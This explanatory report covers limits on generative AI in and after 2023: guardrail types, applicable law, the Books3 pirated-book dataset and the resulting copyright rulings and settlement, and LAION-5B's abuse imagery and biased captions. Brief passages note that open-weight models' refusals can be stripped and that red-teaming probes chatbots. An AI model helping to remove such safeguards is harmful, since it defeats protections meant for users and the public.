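# Guardrails on generative AI in 2023: what limited how companies trained and deployed their systems

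## What counted as a guardrail, and which rules already applied in 2023

Generative AI is software that produces text, images, audio or computer code in response to a request in ordinary language. Researchers had been building such systems for years, but few people outside the industry had used one before OpenAI, a San Francisco company, released its chatbot ChatGPT on the web on 30 November 2022. Two months later ChatGPT had 100 million regular users, according to Barrett and Hendrix's *Safeguarding AI* (2023), a report from New York University's business school. Microsoft, Google and others quickly released rival products. Neither the United States nor the European Union had yet passed a law specifically for generative AI.

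In 2023, people who worried about the pace of AI development called for "guardrails". In the widest sense, a guardrail is any limit on how a company trains, releases or uses an AI system. Some guardrails are self-imposed constraints, which a company writes for itself and can change by itself. Others are external constraints, which a legislature, regulator, court or contracting party sets or enforces. Two people could disagree about whether the same chatbot had guardrails because they had different kinds in mind.

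### How a company makes and sells a generative model

The developer, the company that trains the model, first chooses and copies enormous quantities of text or images, mostly from the public web. Claypool and Hunt report in *Sorry in Advance!*, published in April 2023 by the American consumer group Public Citizen, that OpenAI trained GPT-3, a forerunner of the model behind ChatGPT, on 300 billion words. Most came from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Copyright and data protection law could limit what a developer uses, but an author or a regulator first has to find out what it copied, and Barrett and Hendrix found that most companies would not say precisely.

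The next step is pretraining, in which the developer runs the data through a neural network, a mathematical system with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. For a text model, the software predicts the next word of a passage, compares the prediction with the actual word, and adjusts the parameters to make the right word slightly more likely. Repeating this across the whole dataset produces a model that can plausibly continue almost any text, including abuse and falsehoods, because the dataset contains plenty of both. A run can take weeks or months and cost millions of dollars, so the decision to start one belongs to the developer's management and, in practice, to whoever supplies the computers. Half of Microsoft's first $1 billion investment in OpenAI reportedly came as access to its cloud computing platform. No American or European law in January 2023 required a developer to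 notify anyone before starting a run.

A raw pretrained model makes a poor product, so the developer tunes it. In a common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, reviewers rate the model's answers for accuracy, toxicity and other qualities, and the developer uses the ratings to adjust the model's parameters. This makes answers like the highly rated ones more likely, so if reviewers gave high marks to polite refusals of dangerous requests, the model will tend to refuse them. Developers combine this with red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make the system misbehave before the public does. The developer decides what the model should refuse, and the workers who sort the worst material have little say. Claypool and Hunt cite reports that workers labelling data for OpenAI took home an average of $1.32 to $2 an hour, and that teams in Kenya read 150 to 250 passages on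 sexual abuse, hate speech and violence in a nine-hour shift.

OpenAI decided to release ChatGPT at a meeting in mid-November 2022, according to a New York Times article by Karen Weise and colleagues. Harris (2024) appended the article to *Written Testimony of David Evan Harris*, a former Meta employee's evidence to a US Senate subcommittee. OpenAI's engineers had repeatedly postponed a stronger model, GPT-4, because it sometimes produced hate speech and misinformation. Sam Altman, the chief executive, chose to release an older, weaker model instead, as a "low key research preview". The company didn't need a licence or an outside test result, though opposition inside OpenAI or fear of a later lawsuit could have stopped the release.

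Finally, a deployer puts the model into a product or service. The deployer may be the developer or another organisation, such as the used-car dealer CarMax, which used OpenAI's tools to summarise customer feedback. The deployer chooses the purpose and audience, subject to the developer's usage policy (a published list of prohibited uses) and the laws governing the deployer's trade. Responsibility is less clear at this stage. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), guidance from the US government's standards institute, says that developers often do not know how customers may use a system, while deployers may not recognise that their use carries risks the developer never considered. If the model is open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run its trained parameters, the developer gives up most of its remaining control, and a user with modest skill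 can remove the model's refusals.

### Four kinds of guardrail, and why a refusal is a special case

A technical guardrail is a property of the system itself, such as tuning that makes a chatbot decline to write malware. An organisational guardrail is a procedure inside the company, such as safety reviews of new products by Google's Advanced Technology Review Council, a group of executives. Weise and colleagues report that on 12 December 2022, after ChatGPT appeared, Google's top lawyer, Kent Walker, told the council that the company was going ahead with a chatbot, and proposed a "green lane" of faster approvals. The executives settled on a limited rollout and agreed to call the result an experiment. A Google spokeswoman told the newspaper that the council had no power over how products came out. If she was right, its reviews had only ever been advisory.

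Contractual guardrails are terms that one party can enforce against another. For example, the image generator Midjourney reportedly banned a journalist whose fake pictures of Donald Trump's arrest had gone viral. Developers usually set these terms for their customers, so the terms are an external constraint on the customer and a self-imposed one on the developer. A developer can also be bound by someone else's terms when it licenses training data, but such licences were uncommon in early 2023. A lawyer for Dow Jones, publisher of The Wall Street Journal, complained that OpenAI had no such licence for its journalists' work.

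A legal guardrail comes from a statute, a regulator or a court. For example, in early 2023 Italian authorities investigated Replika, a company selling chatbot "companions", and barred it from using consumers' data. Replika then switched off erotic conversation, which some subscribers had been paying for.

The guardrail that most people encountered was a chatbot's refusal. When ChatGPT declines a request, it restricts the user, and OpenAI can loosen that restriction in the next version. The refusal doesn't affect which books the company copied, whether it tested the product for long enough, or which firms it sells to. A regulator, by contrast, can order a company to stop. Refusals are also unreliable. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, tested Google's chatbot Bard on themes such as climate, COVID-19 and antisemitism, and Claypool and Hunt report that Bard produced false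 and potentially harmful narratives in 78 of 100 cases.

### When a rule leaves a gap

A supposed guardrail on a consequential decision has to meet three conditions: a rule exists, someone can check whether it is followed, and breaking it has consequences. If any of these is missing, the decision is a governance gap.

About three months after ChatGPT's launch, OpenAI stopped training its models by default on what customers sent through its programming interface. Ordinary ChatGPT users still had to opt out. Claypool and Hunt, who describe the change a little generously, add that nothing guarantees OpenAI will not change its mind again. Customers could hardly check that OpenAI followed the policy, because they cannot inspect a training dataset, and OpenAI cited competition and safety as reasons for keeping the details of GPT-4 to itself. A breach could well have had consequences, because the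 Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, treats a broken privacy promise as deception. But the FTC would first have had to learn of the breach, most likely from an insider, so the difficulty of checking also weakened the threat of a penalty.

### The law in force in January 2023

Four bodies of existing law bore on generative AI, and legislators had written none of them with it in mind.

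Copyright law gives authors control over copying, and training a model involves copying. American developers relied on fair use, a defence that permits some copying without the owner's consent. Courts decide it case by case on four factors: the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, how much the defendant took, and the effect on the market for the original. In January 2023 no American court had ruled on whether training a generative model qualifies. The EU had a more specific rule. A 2019 directive lets companies copy works they can lawfully access for data mining, unless the owner has expressly reserved that right. In January 2023 artists and the picture agency Getty Images were already suing Stability AI, which made a popular image generator.

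EU data protection law, chiefly the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), applies to information about identifiable people even when it is on a public web page. A company needs one of six legal grounds to process this information, and must tell people what it is doing with it and respect rights such as correction and erasure. Those duties are hard to meet when a model is trained on billions of scraped pages. The United States had no general federal equivalent.

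American consumer protection law rests on the FTC Act, which bans "unfair or deceptive" business practices in nearly every trade and is broad enough to cover false claims about what a chatbot can do. Product liability, which makes manufacturers pay for injuries caused by their defective products, was the most doubtful of the four. American courts had long disagreed about whether software is a "product". The EU's product liability directive dated from 1985, and only its 2024 replacement explicitly names software. In the United States, section 230 of the Communications Act protects websites from liability for what other people post, but it was unclear whether that protection covered a chatbot's output. Two senators introduced a bill in June 2023 to remove the protection for generative AI, and in September 2024 Harris was still urging Congress to make AI companies liable for their products.

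| Rule, January 2023 | Who could check | What a breach could cost |
|---|---|---|
| US copyright | The owner, by suing and obtaining the developer's records | Up to $150,000 per registered work for wilful infringement |
| GDPR | National data protection authorities, which can demand information | Up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher; an order to stop processing |
| FTC Act | The FTC, by investigation | An order to change the practice or destroy a model; usually no fine for a first breach |
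| Product liability | An injured person, by suing | Compensation, if the court treats software as a product |
| NIST framework | Nobody from outside | Nothing |

The framework in the table's last row was the only one of the five written for AI. Congress ordered it in 2020, and NIST published it on 26 January 2023, after 18 months of work and about 400 sets of comments from more than 240 organisations. It organises a company's work on risk under four functions. "Govern" covers policies and responsibilities, "map" covers the context in which a system will operate and what could go wrong there, "measure" covers testing those risks, and "manage" covers what the company does about them.

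NIST advises companies to halt development and deployment of a system that poses unacceptable risks, such as severe harm already under way, until they can manage those risks. It also says that training data may be subject to copyright and should follow intellectual property law. But the framework does not prescribe how much risk is too much. Where no law or industry standard does so, each company defines a "reasonable" tolerance for itself, and so decides whether its own risks are high enough to call for a halt. NIST warned that using the framework alone would not create the right incentives.

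Even voluntary guidance can change with the government. NIST reports that the White House's AI plan of July 2025 instructed it to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change. On 9 December 2026, NIST (2026) released a successor for comment, called the "SI Risk Management Framework 2.0". SI stands for "Super Intelligence". President Trump had signed an order that September replacing the term "Artificial Intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026).

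### Two readings of 2023

Claypool and Hunt took their title from Snapchat, which launched a chatbot with a warning about its "many deficiencies" and the words "sorry in advance". They listed harms including election disinformation, fraud and lost livelihoods, and judged them highly likely if companies could deploy generative AI "without enforceable guardrails". They acknowledged that OpenAI and others seemed to be making good-faith efforts to limit some harms. But they argued that profit-seeking companies would not regulate away risks that came from the pursuit of profit, and that the government's contributions, the NIST framework and a White House "Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights", were not binding. They wanted a pause until the government had real safeguards. Public Citizen also published recommendations for strict rules "with or without a moratorium".

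A week after the report, on 25 April 2023, the heads of four US agencies gave what amounts to the opposite answer. In *Joint Statement on Enforcement Efforts Against Discrimination and Bias in Automated Systems*, Chopra, Clarke and colleagues declared that existing legal authorities apply to automated systems "just as they apply to other practices". Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC, said in the FTC's press release, "There is no AI exemption to the laws on the books." The other three agencies were the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the Justice Department's Civil Rights Division and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission. According to the statement, a lender cannot excuse an unlawful credit decision by saying that its model is too complex to explain, fair housing law covers software that screens tenants, and a company may break the FTC Act if it deploys AI before taking steps to assess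 and mitigate the risks. The FTC had also already made firms destroy algorithms trained on data they should not have collected, in cases against a photo app developer and the company formerly known as Weight Watchers.

The two readings conflict less than they appear to, because they mostly concern different steps. The agencies had a strong case about use, since a bank or an employer that used a model in 2023 remained under the same law and the same regulator as before. They said much less about training and release. In their statement, they did not mention copyright or generative AI. The closest they came to a release rule was the FTC's point about assessing risks before deployment, which set no standard for how much assessment is enough. The statement also ends with a note that it creates no new obligations and "is not enforceable". That does not weaken the statutes behind it, but lawyers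 at WilmerHale (2023) concluded that the statement added nothing new, and read it as a tacit admission that comprehensive AI legislation was unlikely soon.

Taken literally, Public Citizen's reading is too strong, because *Sorry in Advance!* itself records attempts at enforcement, namely the Italian action against Replika and the lawsuits against Stability AI. The reading is much more accurate as a claim about timing. Each of the four bodies of law worked mainly after somebody had noticed a harm and paid for a lawyer or persuaded a regulator to act, and none required a developer to show that a model was safe before releasing it. In June 2023, Barrett and Hendrix sensibly concluded that the government should both fully enforce existing law against AI companies and give the FTC or a new agency more power over them.

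The FTC eventually followed through in September 2024 with Operation AI Comply, a group of cases against companies that had used AI to deceive customers or help others do so. One target was DoNotPay, which sold a "robot lawyer" service and which Claypool and Hunt had singled out 17 months earlier. It agreed to pay $193,000 and warn past subscribers about the service's limits, according to Claims Journal's *FTC Announces Crackdown on Deceptive AI Claims, Schemes* (2024). Three more targets sold schemes for making money from online shops, and the fifth, Rytr, offered a writing tool that could generate fake product reviews. None was a leading developer, and no case concerned the decision to train or release a model. The commissioners split 3–2 over Rytr, and the dissenters, Melissa Holyoak and Andrew Ferguson, called the harm speculative because the complaint did not allege that anyone had posted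 such a review, according to Morrison Foerster's *FTC Rolls Out Targeted AI Enforcement*. Ferguson became chair in January 2025, and that December the commission set the Rytr order aside.

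## Books3: pirated books as training data

Copyright was the main American limit on training data, since the FTC's cases focused on other issues. The clearest test of that limit was Books3, a file containing the full text of almost 200,000 pirated books. Several developers trained on it, and outsiders know so much about it largely because two of them, Meta and Bloomberg, disclosed their use in print.

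### From a pirate library to commercial models

Books3 began with Bibliotik, a private site whose members shared pirated e-books through BitTorrent, which passes files directly between users' computers. In 2020 Shawn Presser, an independent developer, downloaded a copy of the collection from The Eye, a website that archives large datasets. He updated an old program by the activist Aaron Swartz to turn the e-books into plain text that a model could train on. Presser named his collection after Books1 and Books2, two collections that OpenAI had used to help train GPT-3 without explaining what was in them. In The Atlantic's *Revealed* (2023), he told the journalist Alex Reisner that he sympathised with authors but feared that a few wealthy companies would otherwise have generative AI to themselves.

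EleutherAI, a group of volunteer researchers, included all of Books3 in The Pile, an 825-gibibyte collection of English text from 22 sources that anyone could download. The group wanted books because long texts help a model keep track of context and tell a coherent story (Gao, Biderman and colleagues, *The Pile*, 2021). Presser was one of the paper's 12 authors. The Pile repeats its higher-quality sources, so Books3 made up about 12% of the text a model would train on.

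The group was unusually open about consent, recording for each source whether the text was public, whether the group had obtained it within the host's terms of service, and whether the authors had agreed. Books3 met only the first condition, and even that was questionable because the paper's own definition of public data excluded anything a user had to fetch "through a torrent". Gao and colleagues also acknowledged that the site hosting the books lacked the owners' permission to post them. They preferred to document such problems and let users decide, and they supplied code for leaving out any component. A year later, in *Datasheet for the Pile*, Biderman, Bicheno and Gao (2022) counted 196,640 books and noted that Books3's makers had not fully disclosed how they collected them. They suggested checking for copyright infringement as one use of the dataset.

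Meta used Books3 to train LLaMA, the language model it announced in February 2023. Books3 and Project Gutenberg, a library of out-of-copyright books, together supplied 4.5% of the training text. Meta trained the model on most of its data once and on the books about twice. Touvron, Lavril and colleagues (2023), in *LLaMA*, described Books3 as part of "a publicly available dataset", in the sense that anyone could download it. The largest LLaMA trailed its rivals on a broad exam-style test, possibly, they wrote, because they had used only 177 gigabytes of books and academic papers, while the rivals had used up to two terabytes of books.

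Bloomberg, the financial data company, trained a model on its own archives and public datasets. According to *BloombergGPT* (2023), Books3 accounted for fewer than one in 10,000 of the training documents but 3% of the tokens, the words and word fragments that a model reads. Bloomberg's team did not mention permission among its three reasons for using The Pile, which includes Books3: other developers had trained successfully on it, its makers had already cleaned it, and it covered many subjects.

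### How a journalist identified the books

The authors Sarah Silverman, Richard Kadrey and Christopher Golden sued Meta in July 2023. They could cite the LLaMA paper's mention of Books3, but nobody had published a list of the dataset's contents. Reisner, who is also a programmer, produced one that August. He downloaded The Pile and wrote a program to extract the lines labelled Books3. Each line was a complete book with no title or author attached, so he used a second program to search the text for ISBNs, the numbers that identify published editions, and a third to look them up in an online database.

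Reisner matched more than 170,000 of the roughly 190,000 lines to titles. The rest had no ISBN or were missing from the database, and the number of distinct books is probably a little lower because of reissues. Most had come out in the previous 20 years, and about two-thirds were non-fiction. Penguin Random House and its imprints had published more than 30,000, HarperCollins 14,000 and Oxford University Press 1,800. Books3 included 33 books by Margaret Atwood, 102 pulp novels by L. Ron Hubbard and books by all three plaintiffs.

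A Meta spokesperson declined to comment. Bloomberg confirmed that it had used Books3 and promised to leave it out of future versions of its model. Stella Biderman, EleutherAI's executive director, said the group was preparing a version of The Pile containing only licensed documents. In September, Reisner published a search tool that let authors look themselves up, alongside The Atlantic's article *These 183,000 Books Are Fueling the Biggest Fight in Publishing and Tech*. This time, Meta's spokeswoman referred him to a court filing in which the company's lawyers argued that neither LLaMA nor its output was "substantially similar" to the plaintiffs' books.

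By then The Eye had stopped hosting The Pile after a takedown notice from a Danish anti-piracy group. The notice came nearly three years after Presser released Books3 and did not affect the copies people had already downloaded or the models they had already trained.

### Disclosure shrank within five months

Reisner could check Meta's training data only because Meta had named its sources. In February 2023, Meta's LLaMA paper listed seven, with each one's share of the training text, size on disk and number of passes during training. Meta also criticised rivals for relying on undocumented data, giving "Books – 2TB" as an example.

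OpenAI published far less about its training data a month later. *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) disclosed that the model was trained on "publicly available data (such as internet data)" and data licensed from other companies, but gave no further details of how OpenAI built the dataset.

In July, Meta released LLaMA's successor. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) describes the training data as "a new mix of data from publicly available sources", totaling two trillion tokens. It says that the data included nothing from Meta's own products and that Meta had tried to remove sites full of personal information, but it does not name any datasets. The paper is otherwise long and detailed, especially on how Meta tuned the model for safety, and Touvron and colleagues hoped that "this openness" would help others reproduce the work.

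Meta kept using Books3. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) treats Meta's use of the dataset to train the first three generations of Llama as public knowledge, partly because of the authors' lawsuit. The third generation came out in 2024, after Meta had been in court over Books3 for most of a year.

OpenAI gave competition and safety as its reasons for not disclosing its training data. Meta gave no reason in the Llama 2 paper. The lawsuit against Meta is an obvious possible reason but an incomplete explanation, because authors filed it on 7 July and Llama 2 appeared on 18 July. Other writers had already sued OpenAI in June, however, and a lawyer could easily have seen that naming a dataset of pirated books helps a plaintiff. Copyright law had not changed between February and July, but authors had become less able to find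 out whether anyone had broken it. No American statute required developers to disclose their training data, though the EU later required them to publish a summary.

### What the books added to the models

Because developers said so little about their training data, researchers tried to infer it from the models' answers. Jia and Nagaraj (2025), in *Cloze Encounters*, tested six models on 12,916 books, of which 6,349 were in Books3. Their "name cloze" test hides the only name in a short passage and asks the model to supply it, without mentioning the book. They aimed for 100 passages per book and scored each book by the share of names the model got right. They took the full texts needed for the test from Library Genesis, or LibGen, a pirate library much larger than Bibliotik.

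Comparing the average scores of the two groups would have been misleading. Pirates tend to copy popular books, and a model could know a popular book from reviews and quotations alone. Jia and Nagaraj therefore used an instrumental variable, something that affects whether a book is in Books3 but should not otherwise affect how well a model knows it. Their instrument was the year of publication, because Books3 is lopsided: nearly 80% of its books date from 2000 to 2019, and almost 14% from 2013 and 2014 alone. For a book first published in year $t$, they calculated

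$$\text{Share}_t = \frac{\text{Books3 books first published in year } t}{\text{all books in Books3}}$$

They first used this share to predict whether each book was in the dataset, accounting for its popularity. They then estimated how the scores changed with predicted rather than actual membership. If the instrument is sound, this removes the influence of whatever made pirates choose one book from 2013 over another.

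A book's inclusion in Books3 raised GPT-3.5's score by 2.8 percentage points and GPT-4o's by 2.3. The models got only about one name in nine right on this difficult test, so these are relative gains of 23% and 21%. The relative gains were 9% for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 and about 7% for Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash. The effects were larger for less popular books, presumably because models have fewer other sources of information about them.

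The smallest model, an 8-billion-parameter Llama, showed no effect, although Meta had trained that generation on Books3. So the test can miss a model that was trained on the collection. It can also give a positive result for a model that wasn't, because other pirate libraries may well be weighted towards the same years, and a book from 2013 has had longer than one from 2022 to be quoted online. Jia and Nagaraj acknowledged that their evidence was indirect, but they also suggested that leading models besides Llama were relying on Books3. It would be safer to conclude that those models had learned from the full text of many such books, whatever the source. Even that would undermine the claim that no single collection matters much in a dataset of trillions of words.

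### The fair-use argument and the authors' reply

Developers argue that training uses a book's text to adjust a model's parameters, not to show it to readers, and that most of what the model retains is knowledge of how words and facts go together, which copyright does not protect. Courts had accepted wholesale copying for a new purpose before, as in 2015, when a federal appeals court let Google scan millions of library books to build a search index. Gao and colleagues applied the same reasoning to The Pile, arguing that they had no use for the books in their original form and that a reader would have no use for their version. They needed complete texts because a model has to learn connections that run across many pages. Jason Schultz, a law professor at New York University, told Reisner that the industry's version of the argument was strong.

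There is also a public-interest case for allowing training without licences. If training required a licence for every book, companies that could afford the licences would face less competition, as Presser feared. Some of the developers' supporters are not allies of big technology companies. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, joined library associations and the Internet Archive in a *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2025) supporting a small AI company against a large publisher.

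As part of EleutherAI's argument, Gao and colleagues cited a 1984 Supreme Court decision about home video recording to claim that non-commercial copying is fair from the outset. This overstated the decision, which created only a presumption that such copying is fair. The claim also did not cover Meta and Bloomberg, which were commercial companies that used EleutherAI's dataset.

Authors reply that developers want books for their expression, which is what copyright protects. Facts are all over the web, but books offer long, carefully edited prose, and the LLaMA team itself thought its model had suffered from a shortage of it. Authors also reject the comparison with a human reader, because a person who learns to write from novels has normally bought or borrowed them. They argue that a model can hurt the market for the original by producing competing novels and guidebooks faster than any writer.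 A reader who takes one of those may not buy theirs, even if no sentence matches.

They also point to lost licence fees. Jia and Nagaraj list reported deals in which companies paid for training text, such as Google's $60 million a year for Reddit's posts and about $10 million to the academic publisher Taylor & Francis. Developers call this argument circular, because an author has lost a fee only if the law required a licence. Reisner also accused Meta of a double standard, because after someone leaked LLaMA's parameters, the company used a copyright takedown notice against at least one developer who had shared them.

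### Two judges, two days apart

In June 2025, two federal judges in San Francisco ruled on these arguments. Both found that training was fair use, but for conflicting reasons.

In 2024, the novelist Andrea Bartz and two other writers sued Anthropic, the developer of the chatbot Claude, in *Bartz v. Anthropic*. Anthropic had downloaded Books3 in early 2021, then at least five million files from LibGen and two million from the Pirate Library Mirror. Later it bought millions of printed books, cut off the bindings and scanned the pages. Judge William Alsup considered each use separately. He ruled that training was fair use, and so was scanning books that Anthropic had paid for, but that keeping pirated copies in a permanent general-purpose library was not, regardless of what the company later did with some of them. He thought authors had no more cause to complain about competition from AI-written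 books than about schools teaching children to write well.

Two days later Judge Vince Chhabria decided *Kadrey v. Meta*, the case in which Silverman was a plaintiff. He considered the download together with the training it served, which was better for Meta than Alsup's approach. But he was much harder on developers about market harm. He rejected the schoolchildren analogy and wrote that in many circumstances it would be illegal to train on protected books without permission, because a model can flood the market with competing works. Meta won because the 13 authors suing it had barely argued this point and had offered almost no evidence for it. Chhabria remarked that "these plaintiffs made the wrong arguments". The decision bound only those 13 authors, and it left open a separate claim that Meta had distributed pirated books to other users while downloading them over BitTorrent.

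If Alsup is right, a developer that buys one copy of a book can train on it without the author's permission. Under Chhabria's approach, an author with good evidence about sales might be able to prevent even that. Chhabria's argument about markets seems stronger, because a model can produce novels far faster than a class of schoolchildren can, but his theory did not help the plaintiffs in his case, who lacked evidence for it.

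In May 2026, publishers whose authors include James Patterson and Joe Biden filed a new suit against Meta, alleging that its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had "personally authorized" copyright infringement, according to an Associated Press headline on Fortune's *Book Publishing* page.

### The first appeal, and the cases against OpenAI

The first American appeals court to rule on fair use in AI training sided with the copyright owner, in a case about a legal search engine rather than a chatbot. Thomson Reuters owns Westlaw, a legal research service whose editors write "headnotes", short summaries of the points of law in court opinions. Ross Intelligence, a start-up, used material derived from the headnotes to train a search engine that directed lawyers to relevant opinions. In February 2025 Judge Stephanos Bibas held that Ross had infringed 2,243 headnotes and that the copying was not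 fair use, according to ABA Journal's *Copyright Law* page. The Third Circuit, the appeals court in Philadelphia, upheld the ruling on 29 September 2026, according to Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Upholds Thomson Reuters' Landmark Win in AI Training Lawsuit* (2026).

The decision is narrower than the label "landmark" suggests. Bibas had warned that "only non-generative AI is before me today", since Ross's tool found existing opinions and did not write new text. The appeals judges called the dispute an "ordinary copyright case", according to Law360's *3rd Circ. Calls Westlaw AI Fight 'Ordinary Copyright Case'*, and Ross had built a direct competitor to the product it copied. Sterne Kessler's *Third Circuit Probes Fair Use in Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence* had reported that the judges seemed sceptical at oral argument about a system that serves the same function as the original. A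 novelist could try to extend that reasoning to a model that writes novels, though a developer would answer that its model has many other uses.

Not every writers' organisation welcomed the result. Authors Alliance, which promotes wide access to authors' work, argued in *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) that the court had misapplied the merger doctrine. Under that doctrine, copyright does not protect wording when there are very few ways to express the underlying idea. This is a natural objection to claiming copyright in a one-sentence summary of a legal rule. The ruling binds federal trial courts in Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware, but not those in California or New York, where most of the large cases are.

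The cases against OpenAI are in New York and remain pending. The Authors Guild, which represents American writers, sued in September 2023, and The New York Times sued in December. Jia and Nagaraj recount that the Guild had to argue partly from file sizes. It noted that Books2 was about as big as Books3 and that few pirate sites allow bulk downloads, and inferred that OpenAI had used one of them. Litigation later revealed that OpenAI had used one such site, LibGen. OpenAI answered that former employees had created those datasets, that it last used them in 2021, and that they played no part in the models then behind ChatGPT. That answer does not address the older models with which OpenAI built its business. The Times also accuses ChatGPT of reproducing its articles word for word. Bartz and her co-plaintiffs made no such claim about Claude's output, so Alsup's reasoning would not settle that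 part of the case even if the New York court adopted it.

### What $1.5 billion deters

Alsup's ruling on the pirated library exposed Anthropic to damages, and in July 2025 he let the authors sue on behalf of a class of copyright owners. US law sets damages at $750 to $30,000 per work, or up to $150,000 if the infringement is wilful. Anthropic settled within two months for $1.5 billion. Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín, who took over when Alsup retired, gave final approval on 20 July 2026. ABC News' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026) reports that the settlement covers just over 482,000 books and pays about $3,000 for each. Owners had filed claims for 91% of the books.

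| Damages per work | Total for 482,000 works |
|---|---|
| $750 (ordinary minimum) | $362 million |
| About $3,100 (the settlement, before fees) | $1.5 billion |
| $30,000 (maximum if not wilful) | $14.5 billion |
| $150,000 (maximum if wilful) | $72.3 billion |

The settlement was therefore about four times the minimum and 2% of the maximum. A lawyer for the authors called it the largest known copyright recovery in history. Anthropic could afford it. In the week the settlement became public, the company announced that it had raised $13 billion at a valuation of $183 billion.

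Whether a payment of that size limits developers depends on how much it would cost to get the books legally. Suppose buying and scanning a book costs $20, and a developer might have to pay $3,100 for each book it pirates. Buying is then cheaper if the chance of having to pay is above about 1 in 150. But Anthropic downloaded more than seven million files and did not pay for all of them. Many were duplicates or were ineligible, since the class covered only books with a standard identifying number and a timely US copyright registration. Spread over all the files, the settlement comes to about $214 each, so buying is cheaper only if the chance of paying exceeds roughly 1 in 11. A developer that gains months on its rivals by downloading a library overnight might accept an even higher chance of paying.

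Some evidence suggests that the law changed companies' behaviour before anyone paid damages. Anthropic began buying printed books in 2024, before Bartz sued, and Alsup's ruling quotes its staff as having become "not so gung ho" about pirated ones for legal reasons. Bloomberg gave up Books3 after a single inquiry from a journalist. Meta kept using it while fighting a lawsuit over it, and then won on the training claim. The threat of damages therefore probably limits piracy, at least by companies that expect to lose in court. It doesn't limit training itself, because Alsup's ruling lets a developer train on any book it has bought.

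Anthropic agreed to destroy the pirated files but did not have to destroy any models it had trained, whereas the FTC had required companies to destroy models in its cases over improperly collected data. The Anthropic Copyright Settlement website said the first payments, covering about 70% of each award, were expected in the week of 23 November 2026, more than five years after Anthropic downloaded its first pirated books in early 2021.

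Authors whose books appeared in Books3 alone received none of that money, because the class Alsup certified covered only books from LibGen and the Pirate Library Mirror. Yet when Bartz and her co-plaintiffs sued, they knew only about The Pile and Books3. They learned of the much larger downloads later, when Anthropic had to hand over its records in discovery.

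## LAION-5B: abuse images in a public image dataset

LAION-5B, a public dataset of links to images, included links to child sexual abuse material, which is a crime to possess in most countries. The books in Books3, by contrast, were lawful, and their authors objected to how developers used them. LAION (Large-scale Artificial Intelligence Open Network), a German non-profit, made LAION-5B. Like Shawn Presser, it wanted to give outsiders the kind of training data that a few large companies were keeping to themselves.

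### How LAION chose 5.85 billion images

LAION released a first dataset of about 400 million images, LAION-400M, in August 2021, and LAION-5B in March 2022. Each entry pairs an image's web address with its "alt-text", the description a website supplies for software that reads pages aloud to blind people. The images stay on their original websites, so developers have to download them to train on them.

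To build LAION-5B, Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues (2022) extracted the addresses of images with alt-text from Common Crawl's web archive. About 300 small rented computers then downloaded the images in batches of 10,000, and software removed tiny files, very short captions and duplicates.

The filter that did most of the work was CLIP, an OpenAI model that turns an image and a text into two lists of numbers, or vectors. If the text fits the image, the vectors point in similar directions. For an image vector $u$ and a text vector $v$, the software calculated

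$$\text{similarity} = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert}$$

and kept English pairs that scored at least 0.28 and other pairs that scored at least 0.26. This removed about 90% of the original 50 billion images.

The score measures how well a caption describes its image, so an accurately captioned photograph of a crime passes. LAION used a separate automatic filter, also based on CLIP's vectors, to remove illegal content. LAION left legal pornography and other offensive material in the dataset with a warning score, so that researchers could study it and users could decide for themselves whether to use it. The pornography classifier flagged 3% of the images, or about 175 million.

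People looked only at samples of the dataset. At one image a second, eight hours a day and 250 days a year, one person would need about 800 years to view all of it, and about 24 years to view only the flagged images. A large company could have paid for a review of the flagged images, but a volunteer project could not. Such a review would also have given more people the kind of work that OpenAI's contractors did in Kenya.

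Schuhmann and colleagues wrote that LAION-5B was "*not* a finished data product". They strongly recommended using it only for academic research, and warned against putting models trained on it into products without careful study. But LAION's licence allowed commercial use, so a company that ignored this advice broke no agreement.

### Who trained on it

The paper containing this advice also presented Stable Diffusion, an image generator trained on three subsets of LAION-5B, as evidence of the dataset's value. Researchers at Ludwig Maximilian University in Munich released the first version of Stable Diffusion in August 2022, according to Bird & Bird, the law firm that later defended Stability AI in court. Stability AI, which had helped fund LAION-5B, developed the generator into a commercial product, according to the technology news site 404 Media.

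Google used LAION-400M to train the first version of its generator, Imagen. It then audited the data, found pornography, racist slurs and "harmful social stereotypes", and decided in 2022 not to release the model, according to Fortune (2023). Google's decision was voluntary and did not bind Stability AI, which was using a larger LAION dataset. OpenAI said it did not use LAION's data. Artists who sued Midjourney alleged that its generator was also trained on LAION images, but Midjourney has not published a list of its training data.

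### Warnings in 2021 and 2023

The first outside warning about LAION-400M came within two months of its release. In *Multimodal datasets* (2021), Abeba Birhane, Vinay Prabhu and Emmanuel Kahembwe reported that the dataset's images and captions included rape, pornography, racist slurs and malign stereotypes. Innocuous search terms for women, including some nationalities, brought up pornography. Birhane and her colleagues also showed that CLIP was unreliable at scoring how well captions matched images. Given a portrait of the astronaut Eileen Collins, it scored a caption about a "smiling housewife" in an orange jumpsuit above one that correctly called her an astronaut.

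LAION then built a dataset more than ten times as large, with the same model as its main filter. But it added detection scores for offensive content, an improvement for users who chose to apply them.

In *On Hate Scaling Laws For Data-Swamps* (2023), Birhane, Prabhu and two colleagues tested whether a larger dataset was cleaner. They ran a hate-speech classifier over captions from LAION-400M and from the English part of LAION-5B. The share marked as hateful, targeted or aggressive was nearly 12% higher in the larger dataset. Since the English part of LAION-5B has almost six times as many entries as LAION-400M, it would contain more than six times as many such captions.

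They also compared how models trained on the two datasets matched photographs of faces with labels. The model trained on the larger dataset was about twice as likely as the other to match Black women's faces with "criminal", and about five times as likely to match Black men's faces with it.

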